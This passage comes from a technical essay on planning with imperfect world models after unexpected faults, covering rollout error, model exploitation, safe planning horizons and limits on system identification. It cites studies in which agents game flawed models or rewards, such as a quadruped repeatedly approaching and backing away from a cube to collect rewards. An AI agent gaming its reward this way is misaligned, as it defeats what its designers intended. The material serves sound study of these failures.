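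Part of the fall in visual quality comes from the measure, which penalises the drop from a video's best moment to its worst. That drop tends to be larger in longer videos. Xu and colleagues tested physics only in 60-second rollouts and used the same physics score in all three overall averages, so their results do not show whether physical errors grow with time. Such errors were common in their tests, and some models let the viewer walk through walls. On collisions, gravity and similar effects in first-person view, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 scored 61.5, and each of the ten openly released models scored below 8.

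Other failures are harder to see in the video. In *Nano World Models* (2026), a model of a shooting game generated 46 frames from 4 real ones, preserving the layout of the scene while details such as the weapon gradually went wrong. In a separate test of pushing an object to a goal, the predictions of two of the three models compared barely depended on the actions they received, and planning with them failed completely. Such a model could predict a plausible future and still be useless for choosing actions.

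Long rollouts can still be accurate enough for some decisions. *WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) presents a robot world model that can generate a minute of video. When the team ran the same robot policy in the model and in the physical world, the success rates were similar, and the model ranked different versions of the policy in a consistent order. This is good evidence that an imperfect rollout can support a choice between policies. In an emergency, though, the model would also have to stay accurate when the dynamics have just changed.

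### Shorter rollouts and better predictions

One way to limit these errors is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on short rollouts that branch off from states the agent has visited. On a simulated one-legged hopper, they got the best results by lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Even single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. With their method, a simulated four-legged robot learned as much in 300,000 environment steps as it did in 3 million with a leading method that doesn't use a model.

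"When to Trust Your Model" first derives a worst-case bound that is best with rollouts of length zero, which gives no reason to use a model. It favours short rollouts only after measuring how accurate models remain under policies slightly different from the one that gathered the data. A robot's broken leg is a much larger change, and the agent has few real states recorded since the break to start rollouts from.

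A short rollout also leaves out most of the future. The agent has to add an estimate $\hat V$ of everything that follows the last imagined step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^H \hat V(\hat s_H)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat s_H$ is the state at the end of an $H$-step rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, a five-step rollout leaves 95% of the weight on $\hat V$, while a 100-step rollout leaves 37%. The agent learned $\hat V$ from past experience. A robot with a broken leg may still rate the top of the stairs as a good place to be, because it has only ever walked down them on four working legs.

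In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that short model rollouts can be a larger problem than long ones. They trained agents from recorded data without the usual penalties for unfamiliar actions. Agents trained with short rollouts badly overestimated the value of their actions and failed. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps worked much better, provided that each stopped once several copies of the model disagreed too much. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

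The best rollout length varies with the model and how the agent uses it. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) lengthened rollouts from 20 to 200 steps on a set of simulated robot tasks, and the success rate of a standard method fell from 67.4% to 49.8%. Their own method, which adjusts the world model so that policies trained inside it do better in the target environment, performed best at 100 steps, with 83.4% success, and fell to 78.6% at 200. Its one-step error in predicting pixels was 17% higher than the standard method's, so a low average error does not reliably indicate that a model is good to learn from. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts produced better policies over the range it tested, possibly because more of them reached a success the agent could learn from. An agent in a novel emergency cannot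 find the best length as researchers can, by trying several and testing the resulting policies.

An agent could vary the length of its rollouts according to how accurate its model is in each state. Xiao and colleagues trained an agent to predict its model's accumulated error from each state by comparing past predictions with what followed. The agent then gave less weight to long rollouts where it expected large errors. They tested it in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With a fixed rollout length, learning broke down. The adaptive agent planned far ahead in the three accurately modeled rooms and hardly at all in the fourth, and it learned faster than an agent without a model. But the agent predicts errors from past experience. If a robot's leg breaks, its model may become wrong everywhere, and its error predictions will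 not reflect this until it has collected new errors.

Another approach is to predict many steps at once, so that the model uses its own output as input less often. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) compared models that predict the result of 1, 5, 10 or 25 actions at a time, over sequences of 100 steps in a simulated puzzle. The one-step model's errors kept growing, and predicting more actions at a time reduced them substantially. A model that predicts 25 actions at a time needs four predictions to cover 100 steps, though each is harder to learn. This approach does not help if the robot's body changes, because even the first prediction would then be wrong.

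### Replanning and the point of no return

Frequent replanning is the most direct remedy for drift, since each new rollout starts from a fresh observation. In the example with factors of 1.10 and 1.12, the robot's prediction for the next step is never more than 2% off, and the 43% error after 20 steps affects only the distant part of each plan. Frequent replanning may be enough if the robot has time to correct its mistakes.

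Some mistakes leave no such time. Suppose the robot is limping along the walkway and its legs can reduce its tilt by at most 0.5 degrees per step. The tilt would otherwise grow by a factor of 1.10, so with the strongest possible correction

$$x_{t+1} = 1.10\,x_t - 0.5$$

The tilt shrinks only if it is below 5 degrees. Above that, the robot falls whatever it does. If the robot's model uses a factor of 1.08, the calculated limit is 6.25 degrees.

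Suppose the robot leans 6 degrees to get past an obstacle because its model predicts it can recover. It corrects as hard as it can and expects a tilt of 5.98 degrees, but measures 6.10. It replans and expects 6.09, but measures 6.21. It replans again and expects a slight improvement, but measures 6.33. Its model predicts a fall only after this third measurement. The robot replanned at every step, and none of its predictions was wrong by more than 0.13 degrees. Even if it had worked out the true factor from the first wrong prediction, it would already have been falling.

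The direction of the error matters too. A model with a factor of 1.12 would have put the limit at about 4.2 degrees, and the robot would have looked for another way past the obstacle. It might have lost some time, but it would not have fallen. Designers can add a safety margin if they know how wrong the model might be. With a factor of 1.08 and a possible error of 0.02, the robot should stay below 5 degrees. But nobody knows how large the margin should be after an unanticipated fault.

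An agent also has to replan quickly enough to act in time. Xu and colleagues timed the ten openly released models on a single graphics card. The models generated between 0.8 and 6.5 frames a second, for video that plays at 12 to 24 frames a second. Even the fastest model relative to its playback rate took about two seconds to generate one second of video, and a planner has to compare many possible futures. Smaller models that predict a compressed state can run much faster, but a rover on a sliding slope may still be impossible to save by the time it has a second observation to plan from.

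How much these errors matter also depends on the action the agent is considering. The robot has to predict dozens of steps on a leg it has never used in this condition to judge whether it can reach the stairs. Errors have much less time to grow when it judges whether it can lie down without falling, because it needs to predict only a second or two of movement.

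## How planning exploits a model's mistakes

Model exploitation occurs when an agent prefers a plan only because its model is wrong about that plan. This makes prediction errors more damaging than one would expect from their average size.

A well-known early example comes from *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their agent played a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. A neural network learned to predict the game from recordings of random play, and the agent then trained entirely in games simulated by that network. In some of these simulated games, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way.

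Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. They trained an agent at each setting and tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost the maximum in the model but no better than random actions in the real game. Some of that gap came from a flaw in the model more than from the agent exploiting it. The simulated monsters failed to shoot at this setting whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made exploits unreliable. Up to a temperature of 1.15, agents scored lower in the model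 but higher in the real game. Finding the best temperature still required tests in the real game.

### Choosing the best of many plans

Planning can exploit a model's errors even if the model is right on average about every plan. Suppose the inspection robot on the walkway can lie down, which is worth 5, and its model estimates this value exactly. The robot can also limp to the stairs in various ways, each really worth 3. The model's estimate for each way of limping has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

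If the robot considers only one way of limping, it wrongly prefers limping to lying down about 2% of the time. If it considers 10 ways, it makes this mistake 21% of the time, and with 100 ways, 90%. The highest-scoring of the 100 ways scores about 5.5 on average, of which 2.5 is error. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so the robot does worse only because it considers more options.

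Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, apply it to a planner for self-driving cars. Let $J(a)$ be the model's score for plan $a$, $J^*(a)$ its real value, and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the error. The planner chooses $\hat a$, the plan with the highest score, although $a^*$ is really the best. Since $J(\hat a)$ is at least as high as $J(a^*)$, it follows that

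$$J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \le e(\hat a) - e(a^*)$$

The left side is what the planner loses by choosing wrongly. If the error for each fixed plan averages zero, so does $e(a^*)$, and the planner must on average overrate its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses. This bound on the loss depends on the errors for just two plans, however accurate the model is about the others.

Real errors are rarely as simple as those in the example. Similar plans tend to share errors, so 100 variations on limping give the robot fewer than 100 independent chances to be misled. But an optimiser that keeps adjusting a plan to raise its score can find errors that random sampling would miss.

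After a fault, many of the model's errors are also in the same direction. If a hind leg has failed but the model still assumes it works, the model overrates every plan that puts weight on that leg. Its estimate for lying down may still be roughly right, so the search favours the plans that the fault has ruined.

### Wrong goals and outside attacks

Reward hacking is a related problem in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but does not do what they wanted. If the inspection robot earned a reward for every photograph of a valve, it could photograph the same valve all day. Its predictions would be correct, and it would collect the reward. In model exploitation, the reward can match what the designers wanted, but the agent does not receive the reward its model predicted.

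*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior close to reward hacking in a four-legged robot trained to push a cube into a goal. The reward model gave 1 for camera images that resembled a demonstration of the task and 10 when the cube reached the goal. When practice episodes were short, one standard algorithm learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly to collect the 1s, a strategy that can work even if the world model has no errors.

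*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) connects the two problems mathematically. It proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, there is a wrong reward function that also reverses it, even with a perfect model. The converse is false because in some tasks the reward depends only on the action taken, so errors in predicting the next state can't change the ranking.

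The difference matters in an emergency because model exploitation produces a prediction residual, which shows that something is wrong, while reward hacking may produce none. But the residual appears only after the robot has carried out at least part of the plan.

Model exploitation can happen without an attacker, because the planner can try thousands of plans on its own model and keep whichever scores highest. Securing the sensors and the data therefore does not prevent it. An attacker can also take advantage of it by planting one error, for example by tampering with training data or placing a misleading object in front of a camera, and relying on the planner's search to find that error.

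### Exploits in robot training

Modern world models are far better than the one from 2018, but robot policies still exploit their mistakes. Amigo and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their world model had 1.4 billion parameters and initially learned from 16.5 hours of recorded robot movement. In one case, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and drew the box towards it by what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

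The researchers corrected the model by running the policies that exploited its mistakes on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and retraining the model on the results. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data, they trained a final policy in the corrected model. This policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. The exploits disappeared from the model, but it is unclear how much that improved the robot's performance, because the researchers do not report a success rate on the real robot for a policy trained without these corrections.

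Exploiting a model's mistakes does not always ruin a policy. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained video world models of a robot arm handling bowls, blocks and towels. They then used reinforcement learning inside these models to improve policies that had learned from 5 to 10 demonstrations. Some policies learned actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality. Many of these policies still worked well on the real robot.

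Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies also learned useful things from the model, and that many of the bad behaviours they learned applied only to simulated situations that never arose in reality. They have not tested this explanation, and it is less reassuring in an emergency, when a robot may enter situations that never arose before. When training continued for too long, however, the policies adapted to the model's quirks, and their real success rates fell while their simulated scores rose. A model trained only on human demonstrations did worst, because it tended to predict success when the robot would really have failed.

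Yin and colleagues trained their better model on 30 hours of robot play, including overnight sessions without supervision, so its data contained many more slips, collisions and missed grasps. Training policies inside this model raised their real-world success rates by up to 65%. Yin and colleagues recommend testing policies on the real robot during training and stopping when performance drops, or penalising policies for moving too far from their starting behaviour.

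In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) limited exploitation in two ways. They started some rollouts close to the point where the policy usually failed, so that the model had fewer steps to drift. They also updated the model once during training, using data from the improved policy. Before the update, success in the model could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged. Afterwards, the two agreed more closely.

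On one real robot arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, and on a less precise arm it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. An earlier method that trained in a world model without these protections reached 64.5% on the first arm and 18.9% on the second. Each task had 30 trials, so the improvement on the first arm is probably not due to luck.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduced the reward for suspicious successes. They trained a detector to score each short stretch of predicted video from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable). If $R$ is the original reward and $H$ is the detector's score, the policy receives

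$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With their usual setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, even a success that the detector rates as entirely unreliable receives 70% of its reward. A policy that has found no real way to succeed can therefore still gain reward from an exploit.

On a real humanoid robot, success over two tasks rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts (67.5% to 80.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. In a larger set of simulated tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, but training in the same model without the detector already reached 60.9%. The detector raised success by 8 percentage points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third. Chen and colleagues found that raising $\alpha$ to 1 turned that loss into a gain of 2.2 points, so the right strength depends on the task, and an agent in a new emergency would have to guess it.

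### Reversed rankings

These experiments show that exploitation happens, but not whether a better model could rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in reality and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

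This means that $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ in reality but worse according to the model. A model that overrated every policy by the same amount would not be exploitable in this sense, because a planner using it would still choose the better policy.

The main theorem covers agents whose policies can vary continuously, for instance by making one action slightly more likely in some state. If the model ranks any of these policies differently from reality, it must rank at least two of them in the opposite order. The only exception is when every policy has the same value in the model or in reality.

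The proof uses small adjustments to a policy, which can change both its real value and its value in the model. Unless the directions of fastest improvement for the two values match exactly, at least one adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, which gives a reversed pair. If the directions match everywhere, the two rankings are identical. Because the value function is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement in one small region extends to all policies.

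The result also holds when the agent is restricted to almost optimal policies or to almost deterministic ones, so these restrictions do not avoid the problem.

Still, the theorem is narrower than the title suggests. An imperfect model can rank every policy correctly, for example if it is wrong only about the colour of a pipe and colour never affects the reward. The theorem excludes a model that fails to tell some policies apart without ranking any in the wrong order. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the agent can see the full state. A robot with continuous joint angles and a partial view of its surroundings meets none of these assumptions exactly, though there is little reason to expect it to be safer.

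The theorem does not apply to a short, fixed list of policies. A model can rank "lie down" against "limp to the stairs" correctly even if it would misrank some pair among the endless ways of limping. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no simple general condition that guarantees a correct ranking, so designers have to check each list separately. The theorem's limit and the optimizer's curse are both reasons to give an agent few options in an emergency, at the risk of leaving out the best one.

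### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

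Here $\delta$ is again the model's largest one-step error in total variation. The proof starts from Lobel and Parr's bound, $B$, on the error in any policy's value. If one policy is better than another by more than $\varepsilon$, but the model ranks it worse by more than $\varepsilon$, the model's errors in the two values must total more than $2\varepsilon$. When $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$, those errors can total at most $2\varepsilon$, so such a reversal is impossible. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for the horizon gives the formula.

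With a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The table also gives the horizon for a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible value, calculated from the same bound:

| Largest one-step error | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 10% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4 steps | about 2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | about 12 steps |
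| 0.001 | about 33 steps | about 112 steps |

With the fixed tolerance, a model has to become 100 times as accurate for the agent to plan about 10 times as far ahead. If the tolerance grows with the stakes, the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 11 steps is just over a second. To meet the fixed tolerance over Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps, a model's largest error could be no more than about 1 in 110,000.

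Weaker requirements would not work for models in general, because a variant of the earlier trap example reaches the limit. In this variant, the robot chooses at every step between a safe path and one that leads to the trap with probability $\delta$, and the model swaps the two.

A particular model's reversals can be much smaller than the bound allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives examples in tiny worlds with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one, the largest one-step error was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, while the bound allowed 8.79. In another, a smaller error of 0.64 produced a much larger reversal of 4.35. A model with an error of 0.14 caused no reversals among the policies compared. So the size of a model's error is a poor guide to how much a planner can exploit it, and it matters more which actions the error affects.

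The formula is little help immediately after a fault. If a robot's leg has snapped and its model assigns probability 1 to the leg holding, at least one prediction may be completely wrong. In that case $\delta$ is 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon falls to two steps.

Planning over a shorter horizon has its own risk. The theorem compares reality and the model using the same discount factor, so an agent can meet the condition by giving the future less weight. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a fall 50 steps ahead carries less than 1% of the weight of a fall now. The model may then rank plans correctly for the next second while the robot walks towards a drop it will reach in five seconds.

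### From a reversed ranking to actual harm

A reversed pair could mislead a planner but won't necessarily do so. The planner may choose a third policy that is better than both. Even if it picks the worse of the two, the loss may be trivial, such as reaching the stairs half a second late.

The harm a tolerated reversal can do depends on what the rewards represent. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with an effective horizon of 11, and a fall ends all further reward. A loss of 1 then equals an extra 9% chance of falling immediately. If lying down causes serious harm one time in fifty, a tolerance of 1 is far too loose to show whether limping is safer. The planner's real loss can even exceed the tolerance, because the worse plan may score only slightly higher in the model, but the proof limits that loss to twice the tolerance.

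An agent can also be unsafe without any reversals. Its model might correctly rank ten ways of crossing the walkway when all ten end in a fall. If the model overrates all ten equally, the robot still chooses the best of them, but it may cross instead of calling the control room, an option the ranking didn't include. And if the reward leaves out damage to the pipes below, even a correct ranking won't account for that damage.

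### Testing an exploit in reality

The most direct remedy for exploitation is to carry out the plan that the model overrates and use the result to correct the model. This gathers data about the plans that the planner's search selects, which is efficient because, by Qu and colleagues' inequality, the error for the chosen plan is one of the two errors that determine the loss. Data about plans that the agent would never choose may improve the model's average accuracy without changing any decision.

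Jiang and colleagues provide good evidence for this in simulated tasks. With 1,500 recordings from the original policy, their method reached an average success rate of 75.8% on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings from the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Both additions were the same size, so most of the larger gain came from collecting the data with the improved policy.

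In an emergency, though, the robot may have to carry out a bad plan to make each correction. In the example with 100 ways of limping, an average of 2.3 score higher than lying down. If the robot tried the plan with the highest score, corrected only that score and planned again, it would try all of these before lying down. With 1,000 ways of limping, it would try about 23. A real robot would need fewer trials if each one also corrected its predictions for similar plans, but on a walkway it may not be able to try again after the first fall.

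Amigo and colleagues could run seven rounds because a humanoid that reaches for a box and misses does no damage, and because they had hours to collect data and retrain. Like other old data, the corrections may stop being valid when the robot's body changes.

Even in an emergency, the robot can easily test for some of the mistakes its plan exploits. If the plan depends on the damaged leg bearing weight, the robot can press lightly on it before stepping. A small test helps only if it reveals the mistake while the robot can still turn back, and a leg that holds a tenth of the robot's weight may buckle under all of it.

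### Learning from staged failures

Designers can also collect the failures beforehand, as Qu and colleagues do in SAFER. Recordings of good driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has little data for predicting what happens if a car brakes late or pulls out early. A planner that looks for something better than the recorded driving will tend to choose plans that rely on those predictions.

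SAFER fills the gap with simulated failures. Some are the mistakes of partly trained drivers, and others come from scripts that make an expert driver brake for no reason or keep accelerating towards a hazard. The recordings continue through the consequences. At every step, an expert driving program labels what it would have done and how good the situation is. The model can therefore learn where a mistake leads and how to recover from it.

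Even data full of accidents can teach a model something false that a planner would exploit. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model may learn that braking goes with collisions and predict that a car would be safer if it didn't brake. To counter this, Qu and colleagues rerun each recorded sequence in the model with stronger braking, and penalise the model during training if its predicted risk goes up. This works because they knew that stronger braking should lower the risk. It might mislead the planner in the rare cases where braking is more dangerous, such as when a truck is close behind.

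While driving, SAFER scores 135 candidate plans every tenth of a second, subtracting a penalty for predicted collisions. It also keeps refining its model using its own driving in the simulator. On a standard set of simulated routes, it completed an average of 95% of the distance, more than any method Qu and colleagues compared it with. In a second simulator, it earned the highest reward in both ordinary and deliberately dangerous traffic. The simulators gave the planner an accurate overhead map or distance readings directly, so these tests do not measure how well it would drive with failing cameras.

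The refinement stage ran for up to a million steps, or about 28 hours of simulated driving, where crashes did no harm. An agent in an emergency has to rely mostly on the failures its designers staged. If its model was trained only on dead motors, the planner could still exploit the model's errors about a snapped leg.

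## What can be learned about a changed system in the time available

When an agent meets a fault unlike any that its designers staged, it has to learn about the fault from its own measurements. Engineers call this system identification, which means using measurements of a system's behaviour to estimate how it responds to actions. A better algorithm can speed this up, but it cannot extract more information than the measurements contain.

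A quantity is identifiable if enough measurements of the available kind would determine its value. If two different systems would produce the same measurements, the agent cannot tell which one it is dealing with, however long it keeps measuring. Even an identifiable quantity may take longer to estimate than the emergency lasts.

### Small movements teach slowly

Suppose the inspection robot needs to know how strongly a damaged hip motor still pushes its body sideways. A command of size $u$, where 1 is full strength, changes the body's acceleration by $bu$, and the sensor adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot alternates between $u$ and $-u$, so that any constant push cancels out. After $N$ measurements, the standard error of its estimate of $b$ (the typical size of the mistake) is

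$$\frac{\sigma}{u\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose the true effect $b$ is 0.05, the sensor noise is 0.1 and the robot must estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.025, which is only just precise enough to show that the motor does anything. The robot needs 64 measurements with half-strength commands ($u = 0.5$) and 1,600 with one-tenth-strength commands. At 20 measurements a second, the half-strength test takes 3.2 seconds and the one-tenth-strength test takes 80.

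The gentle test would therefore last longer than the minute or so that an operator needs to take over. The stronger test is quick enough, but the robot cannot yet predict what a half-strength command will do. If the broken leg catches on the walkway and then slips, the test could cause the fall.

The commands also have to vary in the right way. Control engineers call this requirement persistent excitation: the inputs must keep changing enough to reveal each effect separately. Good control tends to work against it. Suppose the robot's tilt follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$, where $a$ is how the tilt would grow by itself and $b$ is now the effect of a command on the tilt. The robot always corrects in proportion to the tilt, with $u_t = -k x_t$. The tilt then changes by a factor of $a - bk$ at each step, and the measurements reveal only that combination. The table compares two robots that behave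 identically at the usual correction strength of 0.4:

| Correction strength $k$ | Tilt factor if $a = 1.10$, $b = 0.50$ | Tilt factor if $a = 1.00$, $b = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A robot that has only ever used a strength of 0.4 cannot tell which column describes it, even after a year of perfect balance. It finds out when it changes its behaviour, such as when a weak battery forces it to correct less. Small random variations in the commands would let it find out earlier, but they would add some wobble and, by the formula above, take a long time to work if they are tiny.

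### Steering and probing at once

Each action an agent takes steers the system and also reveals how it responds, which helps the agent choose later actions. The best action for steering is usually not the best for learning. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this conflict dual control.

An agent that ignores the second purpose can get stuck. Suppose the robot wants to cancel an unwanted acceleration $x$ with a single command. Its estimate of the motor's effect is $m$, with variance $v$ (the square of the standard error). If it treated the estimate as exact, it would choose $u = -x/m$. If it allows for its uncertainty and minimises the expected square of the acceleration that remains, it chooses

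$$u = -\frac{m}{m^2+v}\,x$$

With an estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.1, the cautious command is one-fifth the size of the other. That is sensible for a single step, but the amount the robot learns from a command is proportional to the square of the command's size, so the cautious robot learns 25 times more slowly. It may therefore remain uncertain and keep giving small commands.

Feldbaum's solution was for the agent to plan over what it will know as well as where it will be. For every action, the agent considers each measurement it might get, how that measurement would change its estimates, and what it would then do. In principle, this gives the right amount of probing. It also accounts for the deadline, since information that arrives too late to change any action is worthless.

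The calculation quickly becomes very large. Ten possible commands and ten distinguishable measurements give 100 combinations at each step. At 20 steps a second, a plan for one second has $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, branches. Engineers can merge branches that lead to the same knowledge, but the agent's knowledge is a probability distribution over all the unknown quantities, and few such problems are small enough to solve exactly. In practice engineers approximate, for instance by adding a small test signal to ordinary commands or by rewarding the planner for reducing uncertainty. Someone then has to judge, before the emergency, how large the test signal or the reward should be.

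### Limits that hold for every algorithm

The single motor is an easy case because the robot can measure its effect directly. For systems with many interacting parts, mathematicians have worked out how the amount of data an agent needs must grow, whatever method it uses. Their results are for linear systems, where the next state is a fixed matrix $A$ times the current state, plus the effects of commands and noise. Many real machines behave roughly like this near a balanced position.

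Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, considered systems that receive no commands and move only because random disturbances push them. For a family of systems with $d$ state variables, in which every disturbance fades by a factor $\rho$ per step, they proved that no method can reliably estimate $A$ to within $\varepsilon$ from $T$ steps unless

$$T\left(1+\rho^2+\rho^4+\dots+\rho^{2(T-1)}\right) > \frac{c\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

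Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $c$ is a constant. The theorem covers only very precise estimates, with $\varepsilon$ below about one two-thousandth of $\rho$, so it is more useful for seeing how the requirement scales than for predicting a number of seconds. Halving the error takes four times as much data, as it did for the motor. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, comes close to this limit for stable systems, so a better algorithm can gain little without extra knowledge.

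The sum in brackets measures how long disturbances linger. In a long recording it approaches 5.3 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 50 when $\rho$ is 0.99, so the system nearer to instability can be learned from only about a tenth of the data. This is because a lingering disturbance shows up in many measurements. The result surprised some theorists, because earlier methods of proof had suggested the opposite.

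Simchowitz and colleagues found that, in a system with one variable that grows by a factor $a$ at each step, the error in the estimate of $a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/a^T$ over $T$ steps. If that variable is a robot's tilt, the tilt grows in proportion to $a^T$ over the same steps. With growth of 10% a step, 20 steps make the estimate about 6.7 times as accurate and the tilt 6.7 times as large. The robot that could no longer recover from a tilt of more than 5 degrees would get its best data after passing that limit, when it could no longer prevent the fall.

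These results also assume that disturbances reach every state variable directly. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) dropped that assumption in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* and found that learning can require far more data. For example, noise or a command might move only the last part of a chain, which moves its neighbour, and so on. If each link passes on half of the movement, the robot needs four times as many measurements to learn about a part one link further away. Tsiamis and Pappas proved that, for a certain class of stable systems with $n$ state variables, the minimum number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case is proportional to $4^{n-3}$, so ten more variables multiply it by about a million.

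A weak link in a chain can make the amount of data needed to estimate another link arbitrarily large. Suppose part 3 moves part 2 with strength $\beta$, and part 2 moves part 1 with strength $\alpha$. When $\beta$ is almost zero, part 2 hardly moves, so the data contain almost no trace of $\alpha$, and it can't be estimated in practice even though it is identifiable in theory.

An agent can reduce the time it needs by using stronger commands. Tsiamis and Pappas note that, in the same kind of chain, the number of samples can stay manageable if the energy of the commands grows exponentially with the length of the chain instead. However, a damaged machine can rarely use commands that strong.

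The number of samples needed depends more on the distance from the nearest input to the most remote part than on the total number of parts. In a simulation by Tsiamis and Pappas, the number of samples still seemed to grow exponentially with the chain's size when there were inputs at the end and in the middle, but it grew far more slowly with an input at every second part. So a designer can make a robot easier to re-identify by giving it more motors, or by letting it shake more of its joints directly.

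Learning enough to stay upright sometimes takes the robot less data than learning all of $A$, but not always. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that learning to stabilise a system can also take exponentially many samples when it has fewer inputs than state variables. Legged robots have fewer inputs than state variables, since no motor acts on the body's position directly. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that can be easy to identify but are still exponentially hard to stabilise. Two such systems can have nearly the same parameters and produce similar records, even though no single controller stabilises both.

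These are all worst cases, and a given robot may face a much easier problem. The simulated ANYmal regained a stable gait about four minutes after its motors slowed down, which could not have been predicted from the theorems about long chains. But the theorems do show that no learner, however good, is guaranteed to always adapt in time.

### What prior knowledge buys

The usual way around these limits is to use prior knowledge. For the hip motor, suppose the robot can risk only one-tenth-strength commands and so needs 1,600 measurements. If it already has an estimate with a standard error of 0.03, perhaps from a factory test, that estimate provides as much information as 1,111 of those measurements. The robot needs only 489 more, and the test takes 24 seconds instead of 80.

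Knowing the possible faults can also help. If the motor is known to be either healthy (an effect of 0.25) or worn (an effect of 0.05), a standard error of 0.05 is enough to choose correctly about 98% of the time. That takes 400 measurements, or 20 seconds. LEAP, the method for the damaged robotic wrist, gained much of its speed in a similar way.

Both shortcuts fail if the prior knowledge is wrong. Suppose the factory estimate was 0.25 and the fault has reduced the true effect to 0.05. The robot combines the factory estimate with its 24 seconds of test data, weighting each by its supposed precision, and arrives at an average estimate of 0.19. This is almost four times the true effect, and the robot treats it as precise. The robot that considers two possible faults can do worse. If the leg has snapped so that the stump pushes the body the other way, with an effect of −0.05, the robot will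 almost always settle on "worn", and each correction will then push it further towards the edge.

An agent that relies on prior knowledge must therefore determine whether that knowledge still applies. It probably does when a motor has worn, but in a novel emergency, the assumptions that would save the agent the most time may be the ones the event has made false.

### Watching is not the same as acting

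More data cannot help if the agent has only watched. Suppose the robot has thousands of hours of recordings from the chemical plant, in which operators closed one valve half the time. Leaks slowed in 80% of cases when the valve was closed and in 20% when it was open. The robot now finds a leak and must decide whether to close the valve.

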